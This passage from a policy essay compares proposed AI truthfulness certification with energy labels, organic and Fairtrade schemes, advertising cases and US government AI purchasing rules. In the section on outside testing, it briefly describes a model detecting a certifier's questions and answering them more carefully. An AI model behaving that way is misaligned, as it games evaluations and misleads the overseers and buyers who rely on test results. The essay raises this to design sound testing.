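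Among people who saw local costs, those in states with high running costs chose more efficient air conditioners, and those in states with low running costs chose less efficient ones. Average efficiency did not rise, but the lifetime cost of an air conditioner fell by an average of $10. Straight after the experiment, most participants could not say whether their labels had used state or national prices, because they had taken the number as given. The experiment was stylised, and people may have paid more attention to labels than they would in a shop, but Davis and Metcalf also looked at real appliance purchases and found no sign that people in high-cost places were buying more efficient machines.

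An AI model's rate of negligent falsehoods can vary with the subject of the question, much as an appliance's running cost varies with the local electricity price. Suppose 90% of the claims in a test are about general topics and 10% are about law. Model B makes 1 negligent falsehood per 1,000 claims on general topics and 11 on law, which gives its overall rate of 2. Model C's rate is 4 on everything. Model B has the lower overall rate, but a lawyer asking about law would get far fewer negligent falsehoods from Model C. If lawyers read labels as Davis and Metcalf's participants did, few would suspect this. The certifier could publish a rate for each subject, but each would need its own sample, so ten subjects at 10,000 claims each would take 100,000 claims.

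### Who does the testing

For most of its history, Energy Star took manufacturers at their word. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, tested how easily somebody could abuse this. GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010) describes how investigators set up four fake companies with websites, rented mailboxes and mobile phones, and applied for certification of 20 products that did not exist. Energy Star certified 15, rejected two and had not answered on the other three when the investigation ended.

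Energy Star certified a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator. The energy figures on the form were plausible, and officials told GAO that probably nobody had read the description. The picture of a certified "room air cleaner" showed a space heater with a feather duster and fly strips attached. Energy Star certified a computer monitor within 30 minutes. When GAO claimed that a dehumidifier was 20% more efficient than any on the list, Energy Star did ask whether the figure was right, but accepted an email saying it was. Companies later contacted GAO's fake firms to order products.

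Only four of the 20 products were in categories that required any outside verification. Officials rejected a ventilating fan after the testing body named on the form told them it had never seen the fan. They rejected a light bulb because it lacked certification from an approved laboratory. But they approved the air cleaner, which also needed an outside safety certificate, because nobody asked the laboratory. Requiring third-party testing therefore does little good unless the certifier gets the results directly from the tester.

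GAO did not examine what happened after products went on sale, when Energy Star relied on spot checks and on manufacturers testing each other's appliances. There is some evidence that rivals catch cheats. Complaints from competitors led to a 2008 agreement with LG over how it tested its refrigerators, and the government later ordered the company to remove the label from some of them.

Rivals could police AI models more cheaply, since anyone with an account can question a competitor's chatbot. If Model D's developer claimed a rate of 4 when the true rate was 8, a test of 10,000 claims would typically find about 80 falsehoods instead of 40, and the lie would be obvious. A developer that claimed 3 when the true rate was 4 probably wouldn't be caught, because a sample of that size can't reliably distinguish 30 falsehoods from 40. Policing by rivals may be good enough to catch fraud, but a developer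 near a boundary can gain a lot from a small exaggeration.

Energy Star tightened its rules after the investigation, overhauling its standards and certification process in response to an embarrassing report (Wendt, *Energy Star Beefs Up Requirements and Enforcement*). Houde describes the result as a hybrid, in which some manufacturers need third-party certification and others can still send in a list of products. Manufacturers objected to the cost, and the argument over who should pay has continued since.

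Outside testing does not rule out manipulation. GAO noted earlier findings that manufacturers could use an appliance's computer controls to manipulate its test results. An AI developer has far more scope to do this, because a model that detects the certifier's questions can give them more careful answers. The certifier should therefore test through ordinary accounts, with questions the developer has not seen.

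### How often to reset the scale

As products improve, more of them reach the top grades of a fixed scale. According to the European Commission's *European energy labels* (2021), about two thirds of the refrigerators and washing machines sold in 2006 had an A. The EU added the grades A+, A++ and A+++, and by 2017 well over 90% of those sold were above A. Buyers saw little difference between two plus signs and three, and the European Commission (2021) admitted that the classes below D were virtually empty. The EU returned to a plain A to G scale for four groups of products in March 2021 and for light bulbs in September. It left class A empty at first, so an A+++ refrigerator might become a C even though its electricity use hadn't changed.

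Under the new system, the next reset is triggered when 30% of products are in class A, or 50% are in classes A and B together, according to *The New Energy Label Back to the A-G Scale!* (2017), a factsheet from the European consumer organisation BEUC. Where technology improves quickly, as with televisions, both A and B should start empty.

Following the rule has been slow. According to the European Commission's *Report on the Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2017/1369* (2026), the labels revised in 2019 took four to five years from the start of the review to publication, and later ones have tended to take longer. Five of the six product groups with an August 2023 deadline still had no revised label in June 2026. The Commission doesn't collect sales figures from manufacturers, so it usually needs other data to work out whether a class is full.

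AI could fill a scale much faster than refrigerators did. Suppose each of the five models halves its rate of falsehoods every year.

| Years from now | Rates of Models A to E per 1,000 claims | Models that pass at 4 | Models with five stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5, 1, 2, 4, 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 4 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.13, 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.06, 0.13, 0.25, 0.5, 1 | 5 | 5 |

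After one year, 40% of the models have five stars, which is enough to trigger a reset under the EU rule. If the review took four years, the new scale would arrive in year 5, when all five models would have had the top grade for a year. To keep the pass mark as selective as at the start, the certifier would have to halve the limit every year.

Energy Star has moved faster than the EU by tying its threshold to another standard. Before 2004, a refrigerator had to use 10% less energy than the federal minimum standard allowed to earn the label. The requirement rose to 15% in January 2004 and 20% in April 2008. Manufacturers usually get a year's notice, and Houde found that they released models that met the new threshold within that year. Older models that fall short lose the label. An AI developer may replace its model before a year's notice runs out.

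The definition of a negligent falsehood also gets stricter as the state of the art improves, so certifiers will count errors they would once have excused. The measured rates would then fall more slowly than in the table, and the scale would last longer. But a rate of 2 this year would not mean the same as a rate of 2 last year, and a developer could truthfully advertise an old score that its model would no longer get. Putting the year on the label would help. A certifier could also rerun an old set of questions to show how much of the change in rates came from the models, if no developer had trained on those questions.

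### Making every developer show a score

EnergyGuide shows how little mandatory disclosure can require. Manufacturers send their figures to the Federal Trade Commission and follow its template, but don't need its approval for each label. The EU requires more, including that manufacturers enter each model in a public database before selling it. A QR code on the label links to the entry. Online shops must show the label near the price, and telephone sellers must state the grade.

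An AI rule could copy most of this. A developer would show its score on subscription pages, in app stores and on price lists for business customers, with a link to the full results. People who use a chatbot for free never see a price, so they would need to see the score inside the product.

Mandatory disclosure also makes a voluntary label cheaper to obtain. For most of Energy Star's history, certification cost appliance makers almost nothing, because the law already required them to measure energy use for EnergyGuide and the minimum standards. In the earlier example, a certificate that cost 25 per sale left Models D and E uncertified, so buyers could not tell them apart. If the law required every developer to test its model, both would have public scores, and a voluntary label for the better models would add little to anyone's costs.

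Energy labels give good reason to doubt that disclosure alone would change most people's choices. In a 2024 survey cited by the European Commission, 75% of people said the energy label directly influences what they buy, but Houde's study of actual purchases found that many ignored energy altogether. The Commission also estimates that labels and minimum standards together cut the average household energy bill by about €317 in 2024, with labels contributing 27% of the savings, or about €86, and minimum standards the other €231. The Commission is estimating the success of its own policies, but the split between them is still informative. Under compulsory disclosure alone, Model E would stay on sale, including to people who don't read its score.

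Another objection is the cost to small developers. Chatbots are easier to test independently than refrigerators, because a regulator can question a publicly available chatbot without asking the developer for anything, as NewsGuard did with 11 of them. If a public body ran and paid for the tests, developers would only have to display the result and could not invent their own figures.

### Where the comparison with refrigerators fails

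Unlike a refrigerator's energy use, a language model's rate of falsehoods has no agreed unit and may change from one month to the next. Two certifiers could test the same model and get different rates because they chose different questions, split answers into claims differently or disagreed about which errors were negligent. The rate also depends on users, because some ask neutral questions and others push a false belief until the model agrees. And a developer can change a hosted model overnight without changing its name, so a label could describe a version that no longer exists.

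The choice of test conditions can get a label struck down, even for appliances. The EU's General Court annulled the energy label for vacuum cleaners in 2018, after the manufacturer Dyson complained that the official test used empty machines, which lose less suction than the partly full ones people use at home. By June 2026 the Commission was still preparing a replacement. Critics would have much more to object to in any test of an AI system's truthfulness.

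The comparison with energy labels still holds for how firms respond to a threshold and how buyers respond to a mark, because neither depends on what the label measures. It is weakest on precision, because a difference between two AI models can disappear with another set of questions. Such a difference is no use to a buyer, so an AI label should have fewer and wider grades than an energy label. It should also give the version tested, the date and the kinds of question, and it should lapse when the developer substantially changes the model.

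### What happens when one agency runs the label

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has run Energy Star since 1992, and in 2025 the Trump administration tried to abolish it. CBS News' *Trump administration plans to eliminate the Energy Star program after 3 decades* reports that President Trump had also tried to close it during his first term, but gave up after appliance manufacturers and both parties in Congress objected. Connecticut Public's *Energy Star has emerged stronger after Trump's EPA tried to end it* (2026) reports that during the second attempt, more than 1,000 manufacturers, home builders, local governments and advocacy groups signed a letter asking the administration to keep the programme.

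Congress sided with them. Facilities Dive reports that a law signed on January 23, 2026 requires the administration to spend at least $33 million on Energy Star in that fiscal year, slightly more than in 2024. By then the programme had lost staff, and certification of new products had slowed. Less than six weeks later, the Department of Energy (DOE) and EPA agreed that DOE would take over as the lead agency (DOE and EPA, 2026). The transfer, including the trademark and databases, should be complete by July 2027, according to the status note on EPA's *ENERGY STAR* (2026) page. Supporters seem fairly optimistic. One cited in *Supporters hopeful as DOE, EPA finalize Energy Star transition plan* (Freedman, 2026) points to DOE's success with a similar partnership on energy use in buildings.

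Energy Star survived because it had powerful supporters. Almost 90% of Americans recognise the logo, and companies can charge more for products that carry it. A truthfulness label would have neither advantage in its first years, when it would be easiest to shut down.

A slowdown would also do more damage in AI. Connecticut Public notes that most shoppers probably noticed nothing, because products that already had the mark were still in the shops. If AI developers replaced their models every few months, a year of slow certification would leave hardly any current models certified, and buyers would have no reason to suspect a model without a certificate.

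Charging developers for the mark would make it less dependent on the government's budget. Houde simulated a licence fee for Energy Star and found that it could easily cover the programme's costs with little effect on manufacturers' profits, because shoppers would pay almost all of it through higher prices. Every simulated fee slightly reduced overall welfare, which is an argument for public funding. But that small loss could be worth accepting for a new label that a hostile government might want to close.

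Some critics of Energy Star would go further and leave labels to private companies. Diana Furchtgott-Roth of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, told NPR that a private company would step in if people found the information useful enough. That may be true of the testing, much of which private laboratories already do, but the logo is harder to replace because the government has spent three decades promoting it. A truthfulness label could reduce the risk from the start by keeping its trademark outside any single agency, approving several certifiers and publishing its test methods, so that others could continue if one organisation withdrew.

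### The AI certificates now on sale

The voluntary certificates that AI developers can already buy are designed differently from energy labels. AIUC-1 is a pass mark with outside testing. It requires hallucination tests every quarter, much more often than any energy label requires testing, but it sets no maximum hallucination rate. Its threshold therefore applies to the company's safeguards rather than the agent's accuracy, whereas Energy Star limits how much electricity a refrigerator can use.

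The engineering association IEEE offers a certificate for the ethics of AI systems, called IEEE CertifAIEd. Its criteria cover transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. They concern accuracy only indirectly, for instance when a biased system makes more mistakes about one group of people than another. In US health care, the accreditation body URAC introduced an AI programme in 2025 that is open to both developers and the organisations that use their tools. It concentrates on how an organisation manages and monitors its AI. This matters a good deal in a hospital, but it doesn't produce an error rate that patients or doctors could use to compare products.

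There appears to be no public count of how many systems hold each of these certificates. Energy Star covered more than 40,000 product models from over 2,400 manufacturers by 2009, and it reached that size while certification was almost free and nobody checked most of the claims.

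## Protecting the word "truthful": what organic certification shows

The US government can stop a manufacturer from misusing the Energy Star logo, but it has not reserved the word "efficient" for certified refrigerators. Similarly, if a truthfulness label were optional, a developer without a certificate could still call its model truthful. A protected claim would prevent this by reserving the word for certified models.

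The five invented models show why protecting the word matters. Suppose a certificate costs 25 per sale, the limit is 4 negligent falsehoods per 1,000 claims, and buyers learn only whether a model passed. Certified models are then worth 88.3 on average and uncertified ones 40. Suppose also that half of all buyers believe any developer that calls its model truthful. The developers of Models A, B and C each keep 63.3 per sale after paying for the certificate. If one of them dropped the certificate and just used the word, it would get 88.3 from the half who believe it and 40 from the rest, or about 64.2 on average. The others would then gain even more by doing the same, and soon nobody would certify.

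If the law reserves the word "truthful", a developer without a certificate can't use it. Even if the credulous half of buyers ignored the word's absence and paid the market average of 69, that developer would get only 54.5, so the first three developers would keep their certificates.

### How the US protects the word "organic"

Before 1990, private groups and state governments in the US ran their own organic standards, and the same crop could qualify under one and fail another. The stated purposes of the *Organic Foods Production Act of 1990* are to set national standards, assure consumers that organic products meet a consistent standard, and make trade between states easier. Preventing fraud is not among them. AI certification is now in a similar position to organic certification before 1990, since AIUC-1, IEEE CertifAIEd and the Know Center's certificate each use different criteria.

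The U.S. Code bars anyone from selling food as organically produced unless it meets the Act's requirements. It also bars labels and other market information that imply organic methods "directly or indirectly", so a seller can't avoid the rule by using a synonym. Congress set a start date of October 1993, but the detailed regulations took effect only in October 2002.

The US Department of Agriculture relies on certifiers to inspect most organic farms. The Congressional Research Service's *Organic Agriculture Standards* (2025) describes how the department's Agricultural Marketing Service accredits these certifiers, which may be private companies or public bodies. A certifier inspects a farm or food business before certifying it, and again every year. The inspector compares the quantity of organic goods coming in with the quantity going out, and may take samples to test for banned substances.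 Certifiers must also make unannounced visits to at least 5% of their clients each year and keep each client's status up to date in a public database.

A business that breaks the rules gets a deadline to correct the problem, and can lose its certificate if it doesn't. Under *What has to be certified*, a section of the official online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), anyone who knowingly sells a product as organic in breach of the Act faces a civil penalty. The maximum was $22,392 per violation in 2024. Sellers with organic sales of $5,000 a year or less don't need a certificate, but the eCFR still requires them to follow the organic production and labelling rules.

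Most enforcement concerns businesses outside the scheme. According to the Congressional Research Service, 69% of the 327 cases open at the end of 2023 involved uncertified businesses making organic claims, and 12% involved fraud. Of the 499 cases closed that year, 60% ended with the business complying voluntarily, for example by getting certified or removing the claim from its website. The National Organic Program (2026), the part of USDA that runs the scheme, received 755 complaints in 2025 and imposed over $845,000 in civil penalties. In one of the larger cases in the Agricultural Marketing Service's *Settlement Agreements 2025* (2025), a Texas man agreed to pay $100,000 and stop selling products as certified organic unless he obtained a certificate.

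The European Union's organic regulation protects more words, including the equivalents of "organic" in every EU language and short forms such as "bio" and "eco". The EU's organic logo is compulsory on prepackaged organic food made in the EU, whereas the USDA seal is optional. The EU also allows up to two years between inspections for low-risk businesses with a clean record. An AI certifier could similarly spend less time on developers that had passed several tests comfortably.

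### Fraud by certified sellers

Randy Constant, a Missouri farmer who had certified organic fields, committed the largest known organic fraud in the US. Between 2010 and 2017 he sold more than 11.5 million bushels of grain, over 90% of it falsely marketed as organic. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of Iowa, in *Field of Schemes Fraud Results in Over a Decade in Federal Prison* (2019), puts total sales at at least $142 million. In 2016, his sales equalled about 7% of comparable organic corn grown in the country and 8% of organic soybeans.

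Constant told customers that the grain came from his certified fields, but he bought some of it from other growers, sprayed some of the certified fields with unauthorised chemicals, and mixed organic with ordinary grain. Most of the grain fed chickens and cattle whose meat was sold as organic. The Counter's *In the largest prosecution of organic fraud in U.S. history* points out that shoppers could hardly have told these products from ordinary ones. Constant got 122 months in prison for wire fraud, a general criminal offence. The organic rules alone would have allowed only civil penalties for the mislabelling.

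An AI developer could copy Constant by getting one model certified and serving another. Suppose a developer has a certificate for Model B but secretly sends half of its users' questions to Model D to save money. Users would then get 5 negligent falsehoods per 1,000 claims, which is over the limit, under the same product name and certificate. Like an organic inspector, the certifier could compare the number of answers the developer sold with the number Model B produced. It could also ask questions through ordinary accounts. In 10,000 claims it would typically find about 50 falsehoods instead of the 20 expected from Model B, so this fraud should be easier to detect than Constant's.

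Other frauds relied on businesses that didn't need a certificate. In a $71 million case described in the Agricultural Marketing Service's *National Organic Program (NOP); Strengthening Organic Enforcement* (2023), USDA revoked the certificates of a grain business, and the people behind it carried on by setting up new brokerage firms, which were exempt from certification at the time. The 2023 rule, which businesses had to follow from March 2024, requires most brokers, traders and importers to get certified. It also requires import certificates for all organic products entering the US and makes the unannounced visits and quantity checks compulsory.

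Nobody knows how much fraud the rule has prevented. The Agricultural Marketing Service took a 2% fraud rate from studies of food fraud in general and applied it to the extra money people pay for organic food, which gave an estimate of $109 million in fraud a year. It expected the rule to halve this, and put the average yearly benefit at $24 million to $33 million, against costs of $14 million to $19 million. The case for the rule therefore depends heavily on a rate that nobody has measured for organic food.

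Earlier crackdowns suggest that violations were common. After USDA increased its checks on grain from the Black Sea region in 2018 and 2019, at least 180 businesses there, or 60%, lost their organic certificates. In 2021, USDA stopped accepting certifiers accredited by an Indian government agency, because it had repeatedly found India's controls inadequate in audits. The number of certified businesses in India fell from 4,023 to 1,471 once they had to use a USDA-accredited certifier. The Agricultural Marketing Service sees this drop as a sign of how common violations may have been, though some businesses may have decided that a new certificate wasn't worth the cost. A country that recognised foreign AI certificates would take on the same risk, since developers could choose the most lenient certifier.

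Tighter rules also caused problems. The Congressional Research Service reports that some businesses had to wait for a certifier to process their applications, and that USDA struggled with the number of import certificates.

Companies that build products on someone else's model resemble the brokers. If a travel agency adds its own instructions and documents to Model B, the resulting chatbot may make more false claims than Model B. By the logic of the 2023 rule, the agency would need its own certificate to call the chatbot truthful, while an app store that sold Model B unaltered would not. That certificate could cost more than the $2,000 USDA expected a newly covered broker to spend, which would not pay for many hours of expert fact-checking.

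### Could the claim rest on process?

Organic rules govern how farmers produce food, and they don't promise that the food will taste better or be more nutritious. When certifiers test samples, they mainly check whether the farmer used a banned substance. A truthfulness certificate could work the same way, for example by requiring developers to train models to admit uncertainty and to check answers against reliable sources before users see them.

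A certifier that checked the developer's process would not have to rule on what is true, which would reduce the risk of political capture. The certificate could also remain valid after a change of model if the developer kept following the same process, whereas a measured rate applies only to the version tested.

But many people buy organic food because they care about the method itself, such as keeping pesticides off fields, whereas someone who asks a chatbot about a drug dose cares whether the answer is right. No known process guarantees a particular rate of falsehoods. Two developers could follow the same steps, end up with Models B and D, and both call their models truthful, although one made four times as many false claims as the other. Cihon and colleagues call this means-ends decoupling.

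The word "truthful" should therefore depend on a measured rate. Process rules would still be useful for things a test can't cover, such as keeping records of which version answered which question. A developer that wanted credit for its methods could advertise them using a different word, as Fairly Trained's clients do for the way they obtained their training data.

### Fairtrade and the private route

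A private organisation can also protect a claim by registering a trademark and licensing it. Fairtrade International owns one of the best-known such marks. Its certifier, Flocert, checks that small producers get fair pay and decent working conditions, and retailers pay a fee for every Fairtrade product they sell.

The Forum on Information and Democracy's *A Voluntary Certification Mechanism for Public Interest AI* (2024) proposes an AI certificate on this model. The Forum works on behalf of an international partnership endorsed by 54 states. Under its proposal, the provider of an AI product would first assess itself, and an accredited independent body would then decide whether it passed. A non-profit organisation would own the scheme, investigate misuse of the mark, and withdraw it from companies that broke the rules. Fees from certified companies would eventually fund the scheme.

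Most of the proposed criteria concern the company and its methods. They include a public commitment to human rights, good working conditions, fair treatment of the people whose data it uses, and access for outside researchers. The company would also have to publish regular assessments of bias, discrimination and inaccuracies in different languages and cultures. But the minimum criteria, as summarized, do not limit how inaccurate its product can be, so a model with Model E's rate of falsehoods could qualify as "public interest AI".

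The private route is faster because it needs no legislation and works across borders. The Forum also sees it as a way to keep governments and the industry from controlling the definition, which matters even more for a claim about truth. It suggests giving AI companies at most a symbolic role in running the scheme, and notes that Fairtrade's French branch gives industry one of 16 board seats. But it warns that companies left out may boycott the certificate or launch a rival one.

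A trademark also protects less than a statute. It would stop an uncertified developer from using the scheme's name and logo, but not from calling its own model truthful, so the credulous buyers in the example would still be easy to mislead. Consumer demand could be weak too. The Forum on Information and Democracy says that Fairtrade remains to some extent a niche product, that the public is largely unaware of responsible AI, and that people who tried to certify other intangible qualities, such as safety, struggled to attract companies because consumers didn't ask for it.

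### What advertising law already does

Developers already face limits on the accuracy claims they can make. In 2024, for example, the Texas attorney general reached a settlement with Pieces Technologies, whose software drafts clinical notes and summaries for hospitals. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that at least four major Texas hospitals used it. According to Healthcare Dive, the company put its rate of "critical" hallucinations below 0.001% and its rate of "severe" ones below 1 in 100,000. These are the same number, and neither means much unless the reader knows how the company defined "critical" and "severe" and whether it counted summaries, sentences or facts.

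Texas called the figures "likely inaccurate". Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* explains that Pieces must now state clearly what its metrics mean or get an outside auditor to substantiate them. The second option is close to a protected claim for a single company. It would also be demanding, because an auditor would have to check about 300,000 items and find no severe errors to be 95% confident that their rate was below one in 100,000. Pieces paid no money under the settlement, which lasts five years. It told the HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and had stated its hallucination rate accurately, but the published accounts don't establish the true rate.

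The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, had firmer evidence against Workado, a company that sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. Workado advertised the tool as 98% accurate, but the FTC said independent tests on general-purpose text found it 53% accurate, little better than chance. The FTC alleged that the company had trained the tool to classify only academic writing. The final order, issued in August 2025, prohibits Workado from making claims about how well its detectors work unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" when it makes them. Workado must also keep that evidence and email eligible customers about the settlement.

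No later US case appears to address a developer's stated rate of false claims. Both companies were small and had advertised precise figures, which are easier to disprove than a general statement that a model is truthful. It is also unclear what a developer must do to comply. The law firm Crowell, in *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025), says the standard of evidence for AI performance claims is still developing.

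Protecting the word "truthful" would make enforcement much simpler. Under existing law, a regulator has to investigate whether an advertised figure is false or lacks support. If the law reserved the word for certified systems, the regulator would only need to look the product up in a register of certificates, as USDA does with its database of organic businesses. The law would also specify which test counted as evidence.

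### Which words to protect

A law that protected only the word "truthful" would be easy to avoid, but a ban on every favourable remark about accuracy would stop developers from publishing useful information.

| Advertising claim | Who could make it |
|---|---|
| "Truthful" or "factually reliable" | Developers with a current certificate |
| "Hallucination-free" or "never wrong" | Nobody |
| "2 false claims per 1,000" | Developers with a certificate for that figure, who also give the version, date and subjects tested |
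| "Scored 91%" on a named public test | Anyone, if it is true and they give the version and date |
| "Searches the web and links to its sources" | Anyone, if it is true |

"Hallucination-free" belongs in a separate category because no certifier could verify it. A model that made no false claims in a test of 10,000 claims could still have an actual error rate of up to about 3 in 10,000.

The row on error rates is the most debatable. If Model B's developer had tested its model properly but not paid for a certificate, the rule would stop it from advertising a true figure, which may conflict with free speech law. A milder version would let any developer state a rate measured with the official method if it published the results. Either version should exempt research papers and safety reports, since they are not advertisements. The rule should arguably cover a chatbot's answers about itself, because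 when Model D tells a user that it is truthful, the developer is making that claim through its product.

Certifiers could check the developers they certify, and a consumer protection agency such as the FTC could handle everyone else. The agency would probably learn of most violations from competing developers, who read each other's advertisements closely. A maximum fine of $22,392 would mean little to a large AI company, so the law would have to count each day or each sale as a separate violation, or link the fine to revenue.

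Two details of the organic system would not suit AI. Organic certificates don't expire, and the Agricultural Marketing Service decided against changing this in 2023. Businesses also stay certified while they appeal the loss of their certificate, and most appeals take up to six months. By then, an AI developer might have replaced its model after advertising it as truthful throughout the appeal. An AI certifier would need the power to suspend a certificate immediately when a retest showed a clear failure, with a quick appeal afterwards.

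The exemption for small sellers should also depend on the number of users instead of sales, since a free chatbot can have millions of users and no sales. Providers below the limit could use the word "truthful" if they ran the official test themselves and published the results, much as small organic farms must follow the production rules but don't have to be certified.

### If developers avoid the word

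One objection is that developers would replace the word "truthful" with something else. Food companies that can't call a product organic often call it "natural", which needs no certificate. AI companies could use "trusted", "grounded", "expert-level" and many other words that suggest accuracy without promising it. A rule against indirect claims, like the one in the organic law, would prohibit a slogan such as "the chatbot you never need to double-check", but regulators could not sensibly ban "trusted".

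The rule is partly meant to make developers of uncertified systems avoid the word "truthful". If Model D's developer has to settle for "trusted", a buyer who knows that "truthful" requires a certificate can infer that Model D probably doesn't have one. A company buying an AI system can ask for a certified one in its contract and ignore the slogans. Advertising law would still apply to the substitute terms, at least when they contained a checkable claim.

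This reply is much weaker for the general public. Jin and colleagues found in experiments on disclosure that people are often not suspicious enough of silence, and somebody who doesn't know that the law protects "truthful" won't notice when the word is missing from an advertisement. When Congress protected the word "organic", organic food already had committed customers who had a reason to learn what it meant. "Truthful" has no such following among chatbot users. If legislators protected it now, businesses would probably be the first buyers to benefit, and the public would need a publicity campaign before the word meant much to them.

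## Making certification a condition of purchase

A large buyer can make certification worthwhile even if the public never learns what "truthful" means. It can pay someone to read the certificates, and it can refuse to buy any model without one.

### What one large buyer can achieve

Suppose each of the five invented models has a million subscribers paying $69 a year, testing a model costs $250,000, and the public ignores certificates. A voluntary label would then fail, because no developer would pay for a certificate that neither attracted customers nor allowed it to charge more.

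Now suppose that a government holds 30% of the 5 million subscriptions and accepts only models with at most 4 negligent falsehoods per 1,000 claims. It divides its 1.5 million subscriptions equally among the models that qualify. The developers of Models A, B and C would each pay $250,000 for a test and get 500,000 subscriptions, worth $34.5 million. Their ordinary models already pass, so they have no reason to build a special version for the government, and the public uses the same certified models.

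Model D's developer has a harder choice. It can cut its rate from 8 to 4 at a cost of $10 per subscription, and would then share the government's business with three other developers. It could make the improvement for all its customers or only for the government.

| Choice by Model D's developer | Extra revenue | Extra cost | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay uncertified | None | None | None |
| Improve the model for everyone | $25.9 million | $11.0 million | $14.9 million |
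| Build a separate government version | $25.9 million | $4.0 million, plus the cost of running two versions | $21.9 million, minus the cost of running two versions |

Improving the model for the 700,000 other customers would cost the developer $7 million a year, and they wouldn't pay any more for it. The developer will build a separate version if running two costs less than that. A civil servant would then get 4 negligent falsehoods per 1,000 claims from Model D at work and 8 at home. Separate versions are realistic, since in 2025 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Gov for US government agencies and Anthropic launched Claude Gov for national security customers.

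The developer would decide differently if some of the public read certificates. If a quarter of the public would pay $86.25 for a certified model but only $40 for an uncertified one, as in the earlier pass-mark example, certifying the public version would raise its average price by about $11.60. That is more than the $10 cost of improving it, so the developer would improve the model for everyone, even if a second version cost nothing to run. A purchase condition therefore does more for the public where some people already pay attention to a label.

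A much smaller buyer could still get good models tested. With 1% of the market, the government would offer the developers of Models A, B and C about $1.15 million each, well above the price of the test. Model D's developer would probably not seek certification, because its share would be worth about $860,000, and after paying for the test and the improvement it would have less than $490,000 left to run a second version.

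The cost of the test could still keep small developers out. A small developer with 10,000 customers, 3,000 of them in government, would lose $207,000 by giving up its government sales, so it would not pay $250,000 for the test to keep them, however accurate its model was. A buyer that wants small suppliers has to pay for all or part of their tests.

### The truth-seeking rule

The US government already makes truthfulness a condition of purchase, at least on paper. Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which President Trump signed in July 2025, tells agencies to buy only large language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Under the first, a model "shall be truthful in responding to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis". It must also prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity,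 and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Critics dispute whether this is a test of truth or a political test.

The White House budget office, OMB, told agencies how to apply the order in December 2025. Its instructions, Vought's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), usually go by their number, M-26-04. They cover nearly all the language models that agencies buy, with exceptions that include national security systems and models under free open-source licences. An agency must ask the seller for at least four things:

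- an acceptable use policy
- a model card or similar summary, which often describes the training process, known risks and benchmark scores
- guides or tutorials for users
- a way for users to report outputs that break the principles, which can be a general email inbox

An agency that wants more assurance, perhaps because the public will use the model, can ask what the developer did during training to keep outputs factual, or what standing instructions the model has for handling contradictory information. It can also ask for benchmark scores from the seller's own tests of honesty, or of accuracy on ambiguous and straightforward questions.

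The contract should state which of these requirements are material to eligibility and payment, so the agency can terminate it if the seller refuses to correct a violation. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) warns that a seller could also face exclusion from federal contracts or liability under the False Claims Act, which punishes companies that obtain public money dishonestly. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies. M-26-04 expires on December 11, 2027 unless OMB extends it.

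None of these requirements limits how often a model may be wrong. Model E's developer could meet the minimum with a use policy, a tutorial, an email address and a model card that accurately reports 16 negligent falsehoods per 1,000 claims. The agency must still decide whether Model E complies with the principles, and an official could reject it, but M-26-04 sets no maximum error rate and requires no independent test. It creates a duty to supply documents, many of which developers already publish, rather than a certification scheme.

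The Department of Energy has gone further. Its *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) tells contracting staff to include "minimum accuracy and performance thresholds" when they invite bids for AI systems. The department also wants validation tests before it deploys a system and independent testing afterwards to check for drift. Together, these requirements have most of the parts of a certificate, but each purchasing office chooses its own threshold, so a developer could face a different one in every contract. For now, the rules also exclude the large contracts under which companies and universities run the department's national laboratories.

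### How the duty changed in the GSA clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that the rest of the government can buy through, so a clause in its contracts can reach many suppliers. GSA published two drafts of an AI clause in 2026 and then a final version, effective October 19. Most of the clause concerns protecting government data, but each version also has terms on truthfulness.

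GSA published the first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), in March. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) describes the June draft, and *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) quotes the main terms of the final one.

| Term | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
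|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor's duty | "Commercial efforts" to ensure the system is truthful | Ensure the system is truthful | "Reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure the model to prioritize accuracy |
| Government's tests | Its own benchmarks, which it can keep secret | The same, but it must reveal them if it penalises a contractor for bias | Its own automated tests, including for truthfulness |
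| Suspension | Until the contractor fixes the problem | Until the contractor fixes the problem | At any time |
| Contractor's share of the cost of removing the system after termination for cause | Reasonable costs | Reasonable costs, up to a cap set for each contract | At most 25% of the affected order |

The duty became stricter in June and much looser in the final version. The main obligation no longer includes the word "truthful", although the government may still test for truthfulness. Will (2026) reports in *‘Hallelujah’* that the phrase "unbiased AI principles" is mostly gone too, but that contractors must still hand over related documents and testing methods on request.

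A duty to make reasonable efforts is different from a limit on errors. An agency could prove that Model E makes 16 negligent falsehoods per 1,000 claims and still not prove a breach of contract, because Model E's developer may have tried as hard as Model A's but had less skill or money. The right to suspend matters more in practice, because the government can use it without proving a breach.

The right to test is also stronger than anything in M-26-04. The government can test the same version its staff use, so a developer can't submit a more careful one. If the questions stay secret, the developer can't train on them either. But the government doesn't have to run any tests, the published terms set no passing score, and no other buyer learns the result. A certificate would let hospitals, schools and companies rely on the same test.

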